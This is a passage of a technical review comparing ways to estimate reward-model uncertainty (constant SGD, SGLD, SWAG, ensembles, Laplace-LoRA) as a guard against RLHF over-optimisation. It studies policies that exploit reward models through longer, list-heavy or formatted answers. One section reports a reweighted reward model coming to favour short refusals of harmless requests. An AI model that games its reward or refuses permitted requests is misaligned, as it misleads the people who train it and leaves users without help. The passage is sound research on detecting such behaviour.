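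The method includes an extra training phase, which *Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism for Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) describes as additional epochs after an initial regime such as fine-tuning. Samples from a true stationary distribution would not depend on where SGD started, but these epochs are usually too few to remove that dependence. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) states that its SWAG posteriors depend implicitly on the trained weights from which SGD started.

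The diagonal part of the covariance would cause a further problem even if SWAG received perfect posterior samples. In the two-weight model with rotated features, where each weight is a mixture of completeness and formality, the diagonal part would give both weights the same variance, and half of it goes into the final covariance. The reward differences would then have standard deviations of 0.57 for the ordinary response and 0.98 for the unusual one, compared with 0.11 and 1.12 under the posterior, so the ratio between them would fall from about ten to less than two.

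Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, tested SWAG on RoBERTa, a smaller language model, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They averaged the predictions of 20 sampled models and compared them with the labels of five annotators per example. On one dataset, the cross-entropy was 0.83 for the ordinary model, 0.75 for SWA and 0.69 for SWAG (lower is better). The improvement is real, but it is measured against annotator disagreement, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Averaging over samples makes overconfident predictions less extreme, which would improve this score even if the samples contained no information about which directions in weight space the data constrain.

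### SWAG on a LoRA-tuned language model

Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to reward modelling in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, to answer multiple-choice questions. They trained only LoRA matrices and used SWAG to fit a Gaussian to the weights in those matrices. After trying several schedules, they ran the sampling phase at a constant learning rate, half the maximum rate used in fine-tuning. They then drew 15 sets of weights from the Gaussian and averaged the resulting predictions.

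They also tested two methods that use five training runs: an ordinary ensemble and MultiSWAG, which fits a separate Gaussian to each run. The first column of results below gives the negative log-likelihood on held-out questions from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where lower is better. The other columns give the AUROC for models tested on questions from different datasets. This is the probability that an unfamiliar question receives a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

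| | OpenBookQA, log-likelihood loss | ARC Easy, AUROC | ARC Challenge, AUROC | MMLU law, AUROC | MMLU computer science, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| SWA | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| SWAG | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Ensemble | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

On familiar questions, SWAG had a lower loss than the single model on three of the study's four datasets, and accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 77.9% to 81.9%. Onal and colleagues attribute SWAG's better calibration to the Gaussian samples, because SWA alone was more accurate but badly overconfident.

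SWAG was worse than the single model at distinguishing unfamiliar questions from familiar ones on all four datasets. Sampling from the Gaussian hardly changed SWA's result. This counts against the proposal, since a policy that exploits a reward model does so with unfamiliar text, and spread within a single run did not help recognise it. With five runs, detection improved greatly on three of the four datasets, as one would expect if different runs land in different regions.

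However, the scores are entropies of the predicted answers, which mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so they don't isolate disagreement between ensemble members. The ensemble did equally well when Onal and colleagues averaged the members' individual entropies, a score that ignores disagreement, so its lead may have another cause. The test also used multiple-choice answers, and the variance of a reward could behave differently.

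### Sampling around a 9-billion-weight reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet ran SGLD on their actual Gemma reward model. After removing faulty pairs they had 74,508 comparisons, and they sampled from a distribution proportional to

exp(−300·L(w) − 25,000·‖w − w*‖²),

where w* are the trained weights. This differs from the ordinary posterior in two ways. The distribution is tempered, meaning that the loss has a coefficient of 300 instead of 74,508, so the data count as if there were only 300 comparisons. It is also localised by the second term, which keeps the weights near w*. In a direction that the data don't constrain at all, each weight has a standard deviation of only 0.0045.

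Both changes make sampling easier. At a given step size, tempering reduces the variance from minibatch noise by a factor of about 60,000. Localisation keeps the weights from wandering through flat directions for millions of steps. The sampler also rescaled the step for each weight using a running average of its squared gradients. Once that average settles, the relaxation time in a flat direction is about 40 steps if the gradients are small.

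Wang, Donoway and Murfet ran four chains of 3,000 steps each, with minibatches of 16, and recorded a sample every 30 steps. This produced 400 samples, with 480 comparisons processed between consecutive samples in a chain. This is consistent with the limit of one independent sample per pass because, by the same argument, a posterior tempered to 300 comparisons needs at least 300 comparisons per sample.

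The settings would need to change before the samples could serve as an uncertainty estimate. In a direction with curvature a, the variance of the sampled distribution is

1/(300a + 50,000).

The data noticeably affect the variance only in directions where a is comparable to 167 or larger. A large network may have some directions this steep, but in all the flatter ones the localisation term fixes the variance at nearly the same value. A reward's standard deviation from those flatter directions is roughly 0.0045 times the length of its gradient, which one can calculate without sampling. Weakening the localisation would let the data determine more of the spread, but the weights would take longer to explore it. With a prior variance of 1 for each weight, the relaxation time in a flat direction would be 50,000 times longer, or about 2 million steps, which is about 430 passes through the data.

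Estimating the effects of all the training pairs took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, probably mostly to evaluate the pairs rather than to run SGLD. The SGLD steps processed 192,000 comparisons, or 2.6 passes through the training data, while evaluating every training pair with each of the 400 samples means processing about 30 million. Even if a gradient takes three times as much computation as a forward pass, the SGLD steps account for only about 2% of the total computation.

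### What the samples were for

Wang, Donoway and Murfet used the samples to change the training data rather than to flag exploited responses. For each training pair, they calculated how its loss varied across the samples with the loss on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can recognise the better response when style favours the worse one. If the two losses rise and fall together, giving the pair more weight should reduce the benchmark loss. They calculated a weight for every pair that should make the model rely less on length and formatting, then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

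After the reweighting, mean accuracy over five training runs rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy part, where style and correctness agree, and the overall average barely changed. For harmless requests that sound dangerous, accuracy on the easy part fell much further, from 96.3% to 52.2%, as the new model came to favour short refusals. Much of this drop was traced to 2,112 pairs in which annotators had rejected a short refusal in favour of a much longer answer. Restoring the original weights of these pairs recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy.

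The experiment is good evidence that SGLD samples from a short, localised run contain useful information about how the comparisons shape a large reward model. It does not test whether high-variance rewards are wrong. A preference for length comes from the data, where people choose the longer response 56 to 63% of the time, so it is probably one of the shared errors that disagreement can't reveal. Wang, Donoway and Murfet could correct it because they knew from a benchmark which error to look for.

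They also warn that the relationship between their samples and the intended distribution is not well understood theoretically. A constant step size leaves a bias, and the usual convergence proofs probably don't apply to a loss with degenerate directions. They suggest next choosing the reweighting by its effect on the policy, which would target reward hacking directly.

### No direct test with a policy

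No published experiment appears to have used the spread of SGD or SGLD samples as a reward model's uncertainty while optimising a policy against that model. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the estimates from the complications of policy training. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how a penalty should depend on the distribution of the reward. They discuss obtaining that distribution from ensembles, Bayesian heads and models that predict the whole range of possible rewards, but not from SGD or SGLD samples.

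Because of this gap, the case for constant SGD rests on regressions, classification tasks and theory, and nobody has measured whether the method saves computation for the same protection against over-optimisation. That is the comparison that matters to a developer. The computation each method needs is easier to work out.

### What each method costs

The table is for a reward model with 7 billion weights, which take up 14 GB at two bytes each. Its LoRA matrices have rank 8 and modify two weight matrices in each of 32 layers. Together they have 4.2 million weights, which take up about 8 MB. The head, the final layer that turns the network's last internal vector into a reward, has 4,096 weights. K is the number of samples or ensemble members.

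| Method | Extra training | Storage for the estimate | Work per scored response |
|---|---|---|---|
| K SGD samples, all weights | At least K passes if independent; 50K in the two-weight model | K × 14 GB | K forward passes |
| K SGLD samples, all weights | At least K passes if independent; 10K in the two-weight model at ε = 1 | K × 14 GB | K forward passes |
| K SGD or SGLD samples, LoRA only | At least K passes if independent | 14 GB + K × 8 MB | K forward passes |
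| K SGD or SGLD samples, head only | Very little once the internal vectors are stored | 14 GB + K × 8 kB | 1 forward pass |
| Ensemble of K full models | K − 1 further training runs | K × 14 GB | K forward passes |
| Ensemble of K LoRA models | K − 1 further LoRA runs | 14 GB + K × 8 MB | K forward passes |
| Ensemble of K heads | Very little if the heads share a fixed network | 14 GB + K × 8 kB | 1 forward pass |
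| Laplace, LoRA only | About one pass to estimate the curvature | 14 GB + a compressed curvature matrix | 1 forward pass and 1 gradient |
| Laplace, head only | About one pass | 14 GB + 67 MB | 1 forward pass and a small matrix product |

Sampling saves less training compute than the proposal implies. If each ensemble member makes one pass through the data, K − 1 further members take K − 1 passes, while K independent posterior samples take at least K. Sampling takes less compute than an ensemble if each member needs several passes or its own pretraining. It also takes less if the developer accepts strongly correlated samples from a short extra phase, as in SWAG, but those samples miss most of the spread in poorly measured directions.

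Sampling doesn't reduce the work of scoring. With 20 sets of weights, best-of-12,500 would take 250,000 forward passes through the reward model for every prompt. The extra reward models also take up memory during reinforcement learning, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives as a reason to look for alternatives to ensembles. Saved sets of SGD weights have the same problem and would fill 280 GB here.

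Using fewer samples makes the estimate noisier. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from K independent samples as √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five samples, 32% for twenty and 10% for about 200. The error is larger when the samples are correlated.

Sampling only the LoRA matrices solves the memory problem, since 20 sets take up 160 MB and share the original network. Each sample still needs a full forward pass unless the LoRA matrices are confined to the last layers, because a change in an early layer alters the input to every later one. With 20 samples and LoRA in the last four of 32 layers, the first 28 layers run once and the last four run 20 times, which equals about 3.4 full forward passes.

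Sampling only the head removes nearly all the extra computation. The rest of the network stays fixed, so the developer can compute its internal vector for each response once and reuse it. The reward model is then a logistic regression with 4,096 weights, and a pass over 100,000 comparisons takes fewer arithmetic operations than the full network needs to process a single token. The developer can therefore run thousands of passes, and the loss curves upwards if the comparisons cover every direction, so the sampler can reach its stationary distribution.

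But sampling is no longer necessary for a model this small. Its 4,096 × 4,096 curvature matrix fits in 67 MB, so a Laplace approximation can compute the variance of each reward directly, without the sampling error of a small K. In this case, neither method includes uncertainty about the internal vectors that the head combines.

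## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble replaces one long sampling run with several ordinary training runs. Ensembles have reduced over-optimisation in most experiments with a policy. How much they help depends on what makes their members differ, and they help most when the members start from separately pretrained language models. Weights saved during a single SGD run lack this source of variety.

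### Where the disagreement comes from

The members of an ensemble can differ in four ways:

- A pretrained language model has no layer that outputs a reward, so each member gets a new reward head with random starting weights.
- Each member sees the comparisons in a different random order.
- Each member may train on its own resampled dataset, made by drawing N comparisons from the original N with repeats allowed (a bootstrap).
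- Each member may start from a language model that developers pretrained separately, with its own random seed.

The two-weight model has no pretraining stage, but we can calculate the effects of the other sources. For the table, we treat the loss as quadratic and use the tuned learning rate of 0.198 with minibatches of 100. "Full" training means the learning rate falls until the weights stop at a minimum.

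| How the members differ | Training | Standard deviation, ordinary response | Standard deviation, unusual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data order | Full | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled data | Full | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| Resampled data | One pass | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Random starting weights and data order | One pass | 0.18 | 4.8 |

Data order makes no difference after full training because the loss has only one minimum. Resampling the data gives each member a different minimum, and these minima have the sandwich covariance A⁻¹CA⁻¹/N. Here that equals the posterior covariance, so the standard deviations are exactly right. After one pass, however, the members' formality weights are close together only because they have barely moved from their shared starting value.

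The last row assumes starting weights with a standard deviation of 1. One pass removes about 98% of the initial differences in completeness but only 4% of those in formality. The spread is therefore widest where the comparisons provide the least information, as it should be, but its size depends on the starting weights and the length of training.

An ensemble's spread therefore matches the posterior only in special cases. It isn't a stationary distribution either, because each member contributes only its final weights. But separate runs can end in different regions of low loss, which is an advantage of ensembles that the two-weight model can't show.

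In an ensemble of fine-tuned reward models, only the head of each model starts from random weights. All the other weights start from the same values in every model, unless the developers vary the pretraining.

### How well disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving tested ensembles whose members had different random heads and data. For each member, a comparison counted either twice or not at all. After full training, this gives the same covariance as a bootstrap. They fine-tuned all the weights of language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset.

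They first used the disagreement for active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 random comparisons and selected the one on which the members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

To check whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities, which let them calculate the error of every prediction. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. They suspected the members were too similar because all of them came from one pretrained model, and suggested thousands of members might be enough.

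The low correlation is weaker evidence against the estimates than it seems, because even a perfect standard deviation gives only the likely size of an error. If the errors are Gaussian and their true standard deviations typically vary by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, a perfect estimate would also have a rank correlation of about 0.36 with the size of the errors. Under the same assumptions, using thousands of ensemble members would hardly raise the correlation, since 42 are already enough to estimate each variance to within about 22%. The test also used ordinary summaries, and uncertainty may vary much more across the text that a policy produces when it exploits a reward model.

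### Protection against over-optimisation

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles on that kind of text. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the head's random initialization and the data order. Most of their reward models had 44 million parameters. The labels came from a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

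They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. (Hahami and colleagues derive all three as limits or approximations of one formula.) In best-of-12,500 sampling, all three improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The mean still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels, but the two more conservative rules did not.

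Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues trained the policy for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

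In the experiment with noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy maximised their mean score, but by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy therefore drifted towards responses on which the members disagreed, and the penalty largely prevented this. This is good evidence that disagreement can detect some forms of exploitation. However, random label flips are an easy kind of error to detect, because they favour no particular style of response. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, all five members will learn the same preference.

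### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave them 25 reward models for every size and task.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. For the largest size on TL;DR summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed much more on text that one of them had selected. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries 2.63, and reward models from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35. The gap was 0.25 when only the fine-tuning seed changed, slightly less than half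 the 0.53 gap when the pretraining seed changed.

The same pattern appeared in the policy's outputs. In best-of-64 sampling on TL;DR, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the original policy's summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection. This win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for an ensemble of five pretraining seeds.

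Reinforcement learning against the smallest reward models led to over-optimisation in every case. The table gives the larger model's average score for summaries from the policy trained with each ensemble's mean score as the reward.

| Reward | KL coefficient 0.03 | KL coefficient 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Five pretraining seeds | −0.34 | −0.82 |

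Weakening the KL penalty made the summaries worse with all three rewards, but the decline with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds was less than half of that with a single model. These scores may be too favourable, because the larger reward model that produced them was trained on the same comparisons as the rewards. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, showed more over-optimisation.

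### Errors that every member shares

Even separately pretrained reward models made some of the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found lists in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in their dialogue data. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of reward models pretrained from different seeds, about half of the policy's responses contained lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post when the policy was trained for quality. They became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. The ensemble members all favoured these changes, so measuring their disagreement could not detect the mistakes.

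The likely reason is that a policy can produce answers far outside the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. In the two-weight model, for example, every member would score very formal answers too highly, regardless of which comparisons it was trained on or which weights it started from.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the problem mathematically. Suppose each of J reward models has an error c + u, where c is the same for all members and u is independent for each. Then

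Var(error of the mean score) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected variance between members = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J.

The shared error c doesn't appear in the second formula. If Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 0.1, the mean of five scores has an error with a standard deviation of about 1.01, but the standard deviation among the five scores is only about 0.28. No analysis of the scores can reveal c, because adding some amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from c leaves every score unchanged. Finding c requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements or a check of the answer.

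Afrin and Shihab tested existing models and found that four evaluators reduced the error variance only as much as 1.5 independent ones would have. This implies an average correlation of 0.56 between the evaluators' errors, at which even an unlimited number of evaluators would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. Both equivalents may be somewhat too low, because the errors were measured against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors that all four evaluators share. However, the four evaluators were different models, and the errors of seeds of a single model would probably be more correlated.

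### Diversity within one training run

Weights saved during one SGD run have even more in common than reward models fine-tuned with different seeds. They come from the same pretrained model, dataset and starting head, and each set continues from the one before. A short sampling phase therefore probably produces reward models that differ no more than those fine-tuned with different seeds. If so, in the experiment with the best of 64 summaries, they would have revealed less than half as much of the overestimate as reward models with different pretraining seeds did.

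The inference is less secure for long runs. One-pass fine-tuning hardly moves the weights in poorly measured directions, while SGLD explores these directions if it runs long enough. In the two-weight model, the standard deviation for the unusual response is 0.05 across ensemble members trained for one pass on resampled data, but it eventually reaches 1.17 under SGLD at a learning rate of 1. A long SGLD run could therefore show more uncertainty than an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds, but it would need far more than the few extra passes that make the proposal attractive.

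Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how much image classifiers' predictions differ within one training run and across runs. Networks saved during one run made similar predictions, while networks trained from different random weights were about equally accurate but disagreed on many more images. Fort et al. also fitted Gaussians to the weights from late in a run, much as SWAG does, and sampled new networks from those Gaussians. The sampled networks could be far apart in weight space, but their predictions stayed close to those of the original run. The gap between sampling around one run and training separate networks was larger for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

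The result applies only indirectly to reward models. Fort and colleagues trained every network from scratch, so their runs are more like pretraining runs with different seeds than fine-tuning runs with different seeds. They used learning rates that fell during training and left SGLD and similar samplers out of their main comparison. Onal and colleagues' LoRA experiment is closer to reward-model training, since all its runs started from the same pretrained model. In that experiment, an ensemble of five runs detected unfamiliar questions better than SWAG samples from one run.

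A direct test on reward models would be fairly easy. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their dialogue and TL;DR reward models at a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, and they released the pretrained language models. Someone could repeat the fine-tuning, save weights late in each run, and compare how much the scores vary within a run, between fine-tuning seeds, and between pretraining seeds.

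### Cheaper ensembles

Sharing most of the network greatly reduces the compute an ensemble needs, but any error in the shared part affects every member. A LoRA ensemble shares only the pretrained weights. A multi-head ensemble shares the whole network except for the reward heads, so all its members score a response from the same internal vector. The heads can't distinguish a correct answer from a confident wrong one if that vector doesn't encode the difference.

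The members of a LoRA ensemble can at least differ in how they process the text. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. But LoRA members all start from the same pretrained model, and using different pretrained models was the source of diversity that helped most in the T5 experiments.

Multi-head ensembles can still perform well. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared three heads on a shared network with three separate reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, using the lowest score as the reward in both cases. After 15 epochs of PPO, the two methods reached similar gold scores, and both avoided much of the decline that occurred with a single reward model. The multi-head model needed one epoch of reward training, compared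 with three for each separate model. The experiment used one dataset and three seeds per method, so it doesn't rule out a moderate difference between the methods.

Large disagreement between heads isn't necessarily informative. The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* were heads on one partly trained Gemma 2B network, which stayed frozen while they trained. Their scores for the same response had a median variance above 3 in every benchmark category. But each head was a logistic regression on the same internal vectors, so with full training they would all have reached the same minimum, provided the comparisons covered every direction.

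Unfinished training probably explains most of the disagreement between the heads. They trained for half an epoch, or 2,060 steps, at a learning rate that started at 10⁻⁵ and then fell. With AdamW, a weight could move by only about 0.01, which is no more than the usual size of a random starting weight in such a head. The variance would then depend mainly on the length of the internal vector, which one can calculate from a single model. Random starting weights play the same role in the two-weight model, but here even the well-measured directions may have had too little time to converge.

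### Recent evidence on whether ensembles help

Newer experiments are less favourable to ensembles than the early ones. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, separately trained five reward models with 8 billion parameters each. The models disagreed about as much on ordinary chat as on unfamiliar material, including mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese and Japanese. One possible reason is that they measured the spread of the raw scores, which includes differences that affect all responses to a prompt equally. Like the constant b in the two-weight model, these differences can hide uncertainty about how the responses compare.

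They also trained a policy with PPO and compared its answers with those of GPT-4o, using another language model as the judge. With a single reward model, the win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps. With ensembles, it peaked after 896 steps, at 47.0% for the mean score, 47.8% for the mean minus a variance penalty and 50.3% for the lowest score. The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly improved the best policy. The study used ensembles as a baseline for its own method, which reached 54.7%.

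Afrin and Shihab found a modest benefit from combining evaluators. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school-level maths problems with checkable answers, and evaluators chose between them. Single evaluators chose a correct answer for about 7% of the problems on average, compared with 10% when choosing by the mean score of five evaluators. Perfect selection would have reached 37%. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean gave 10.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for the mean alone.

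Eisenstein and colleagues also found little advantage in using the ensemble's disagreement. For their largest ensemble of pretraining seeds on TL;DR, the win rate was 90.0% with the mean score, 89.5% with the mean minus one standard deviation and 88.3% with the lowest score. The cautious rules clearly helped in the study by Coste and colleagues, perhaps because it used noisy labels and much smaller reward models.

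Much of an ensemble's benefit seems to come from averaging models that make different mistakes. Weights that constant SGD saves around one minimum make mostly the same mistakes, so their average score is close to the score of a single reward model at the minimum. The proposal therefore depends on the variance of the scores, and using the variance has improved results less consistently than using the average.

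## Laplace approximations and Bayesian reward heads

A Laplace approximation calculates the posterior covariance from the curvature of the loss, so it doesn't need thousands of SGD steps to estimate it. The resulting reward variance is largest where the training comparisons were sparse, a property that constant SGD's equal spread lacks. Developers can apply the method to a reward model's LoRA weights or only to its final layer, which then becomes a Bayesian reward head. The method reduced over-optimisation in experiments with small reward models, but its estimate depends on a prior and on internal features that developers can't check using the comparisons.

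### From curvature to reward variance

The calculation is simplest for a linear head, which computes the reward as θᵀz. Here z is the network's last internal vector for a response (its features), and θ contains the head's weights. A Gaussian prior gives each weight a mean of zero and a variance of 1/λ. The most probable weights, θ̂, then minimise

−Σ log σ(θᵀd) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the comparisons and d = z⁺ − z⁻ is the difference in features between the preferred and the rejected response. Differentiating twice gives the Hessian of the negative log posterior,

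H = Σ p(1−p)·ddᵀ + λI,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. The posterior is approximately a Gaussian centred on θ̂ with covariance H⁻¹, so the variance of a reward is zᵀH⁻¹z. To compare a response with a reference response, one replaces z with the difference between their features.

Each comparison adds curvature only along its own d, so directions that few comparisons cover have low curvature in H and high variance in H⁻¹. With λ = 1, the two-weight model has curvature of about 2,001 for completeness and 21 for formality. The Laplace standard deviation is 0.11 for the ordinary response and 1.09 for the unusual one, whereas constant SGD gives 0.16 for both.

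The factor p(1−p) gives less weight to choices that the model predicts confidently. A comparison adds 0.25 times ddᵀ if the model gives both responses equal chances, but only 0.01 times ddᵀ if it predicts the choice with 99% confidence. If a reward model memorises its data and its predicted probability for every recorded choice rises from 73% to 99%, the Laplace standard deviations become about 4.5 times larger. Those from constant SGD shrink, so the Laplace approximation is the more cautious of the two after memorisation.

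The curvature is also informative before training finishes. After one pass of SGD from zero, the formality weight in the two-weight model has reached only 0.045. A Laplace approximation at that point gives standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.98 for the two responses, so the unusual response still has the larger one. But the approximation assumes the weights are at the minimum, and the formality weight is almost five of its standard deviations below its value there.

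People may also choose differently from what the model predicts. For a head, the pass that computes H can also estimate the gradient-noise covariance, and the two matrices give the sandwich covariance without sampling.

### Laplace approximations for LoRA weights

A Bayesian head leaves out uncertainty in the rest of the network. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) extends the Laplace approximation to all the LoRA weights, a method called Laplace-LoRA. The reward is not linear in these weights, so the method approximates it with a linear function around θ̂. The reward's variance is then gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is its gradient with respect to the LoRA weights.

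The alternative is to draw sets of weights from the Gaussian and score the response with each. Earlier studies usually found the straight-line version more accurate, probably because the Gaussian can be very wide in flat directions, and weights drawn far from θ̂ may produce meaningless rewards.

Both versions can fail where the loss is flat. In the earlier example that replaces the formality weight with w², the best value of w is zero. For a response with five extra units of formality, the exact posterior gives the reward a standard deviation of 0.52. With λ = 1, the straight-line version gives zero because the reward's slope is zero at w = 0, while drawing w from the Gaussian gives 7.1. A LoRA product whose two factors are both near zero has the same problem.

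With about 6 million LoRA weights, the full Hessian is far too large to store. Laplace-LoRA makes the calculation affordable with four approximations:

- It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, the covariance of the gradients that the model's own predictions imply. The Hessian of a network can have negative eigenvalues, which would imply negative variances, but the Fisher matrix can't.
- It ignores correlations between different weight matrices.
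- It splits each matrix's curvature into one factor for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a LoRA matrix of 8 by 4,096 weights, this reduces more than a billion entries to about 17 million.
- It keeps only the main directions of the larger factor, which would otherwise be as big as the weight matrix that LoRA leaves fixed. The discarded directions retain only the prior's curvature, so they look more uncertain than they are.

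A diagonal matrix would be even simpler, but Yang and colleagues found that it gave no consistent improvement, as one would expect from the two-weight model with rotated features.

"Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models" fine-tunes LLaMA-2-7B on six question-answering datasets and measures the expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. On the smaller of its two Winogrande datasets, the error was 31.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 22.8% with a Laplace approximation for the output layer only, and 2.1% with one for all the LoRA weights. On OpenBookQA, the figures were 16.1%, 15.8% and 6.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from extending the approximation beyond the output layer, which a Bayesian reward head would not do.

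Laplace-LoRA's better calibration is only weak evidence that it can identify individual bad rewards. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's outputs by one number, which developers fit on held-out data. In a separate test with held-out data, it was nearly as well calibrated as Laplace-LoRA on several datasets and had lower calibration error on ARC-Challenge (4.6% against 7.5%). But dividing every reward by the same number would not change which response has the highest reward.

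A newer comparison, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur et al., 2026), is less favourable. It tested Laplace-LoRA and other Bayesian methods on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Laplace-LoRA performed inconsistently across datasets and needed far more memory than the other methods to make predictions. The earlier study reported only 1 to 5% extra memory, but it measured memory during fine-tuning, not prediction. A reward model might need less memory than these classifiers because its single output requires only one gradient per response.

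Samplawski and colleagues also found that Bayesian methods lost their advantage over ordinary fine-tuning as the training set grew. Reward models often train on tens of thousands of comparisons, so the benefit for ordinary responses may be small. Reward exploitation is closer to their test on unfamiliar inputs, in which they added heavy noise to medical images. In that test, Laplace-LoRA assigned much lower confidence to its wrong answers than ordinary fine-tuning did, although temperature scaling again did well.

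### Best-of-n with a Laplace penalty

Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to reward models in 2024. They fine-tuned a proxy with 70 million parameters on labels from a gold model with 7 billion. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters then generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They selected responses by the proxy's reward minus k times either the reward's standard deviation or its variance, for several values of k.

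Without a penalty, the gold score began to fall at large n. Both penalties improved it considerably, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at small n. The penalty also grew with n, so stronger selection was picking responses with higher uncertainty under the Laplace approximation. This is direct evidence that spread in the weights can reveal the responses that selection exploits, which has yet to be shown with constant SGD. However, the proxy was tiny, the experiment used a gold model instead of people, and the results cover only best-of-n sampling.

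One reason to prefer the variance is that an uncertain constant shared by all responses to a prompt adds the same amount to every variance, as long as it is independent of the other weights. The constant therefore doesn't affect how the responses rank under a variance penalty, but it does affect a penalty based on the standard deviation. Adding the constant b to the two-weight model shrinks the gap between the raw standard deviations from 0.58 to 0.20 but leaves the gap between the variances at 0.44.

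The other comes from Hahami and colleagues' formula, which replaces the reward r with −β log E[e^(−r/β)], where β is the weight of the KL penalty. For a Gaussian reward, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. At β = 0.5, the ordinary response's reward falls from 5 to 4.99 and the unusual one's from 6 to about 4.8, so the ordinary response scores higher.

Yang and colleagues also combined Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble. The ensemble clearly outperformed the single model, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further. Their formula divides the sum of the members' variances by the square of their number, which is correct only if the members' errors are independent, but all the members trained on the same comparisons. In the two-weight model, five fully trained members would be identical, and the formula would make the standard deviation of their mean too small by a factor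 of 2.2. A larger k can correct for this. The formula also omits the disagreement between members, which might have added information.

### Last-layer uncertainty in reinforcement learning

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* used a related estimate while training a policy. It defines the uncertainty of a response as

U = b·√(zᵀM⁻¹z), with M = λI + Σ zzᵀ,

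where the sum runs over all the individual responses in the comparisons and b sets the size of a confidence region around the head's weights.

The researchers first used PPO without a KL penalty to train a policy against a 7-billion-parameter proxy. U rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. It tracked the gap more closely than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models did, especially on TL;DR summaries. This is encouraging, but the gap tends to grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, so other measures of that movement might also track the gap.

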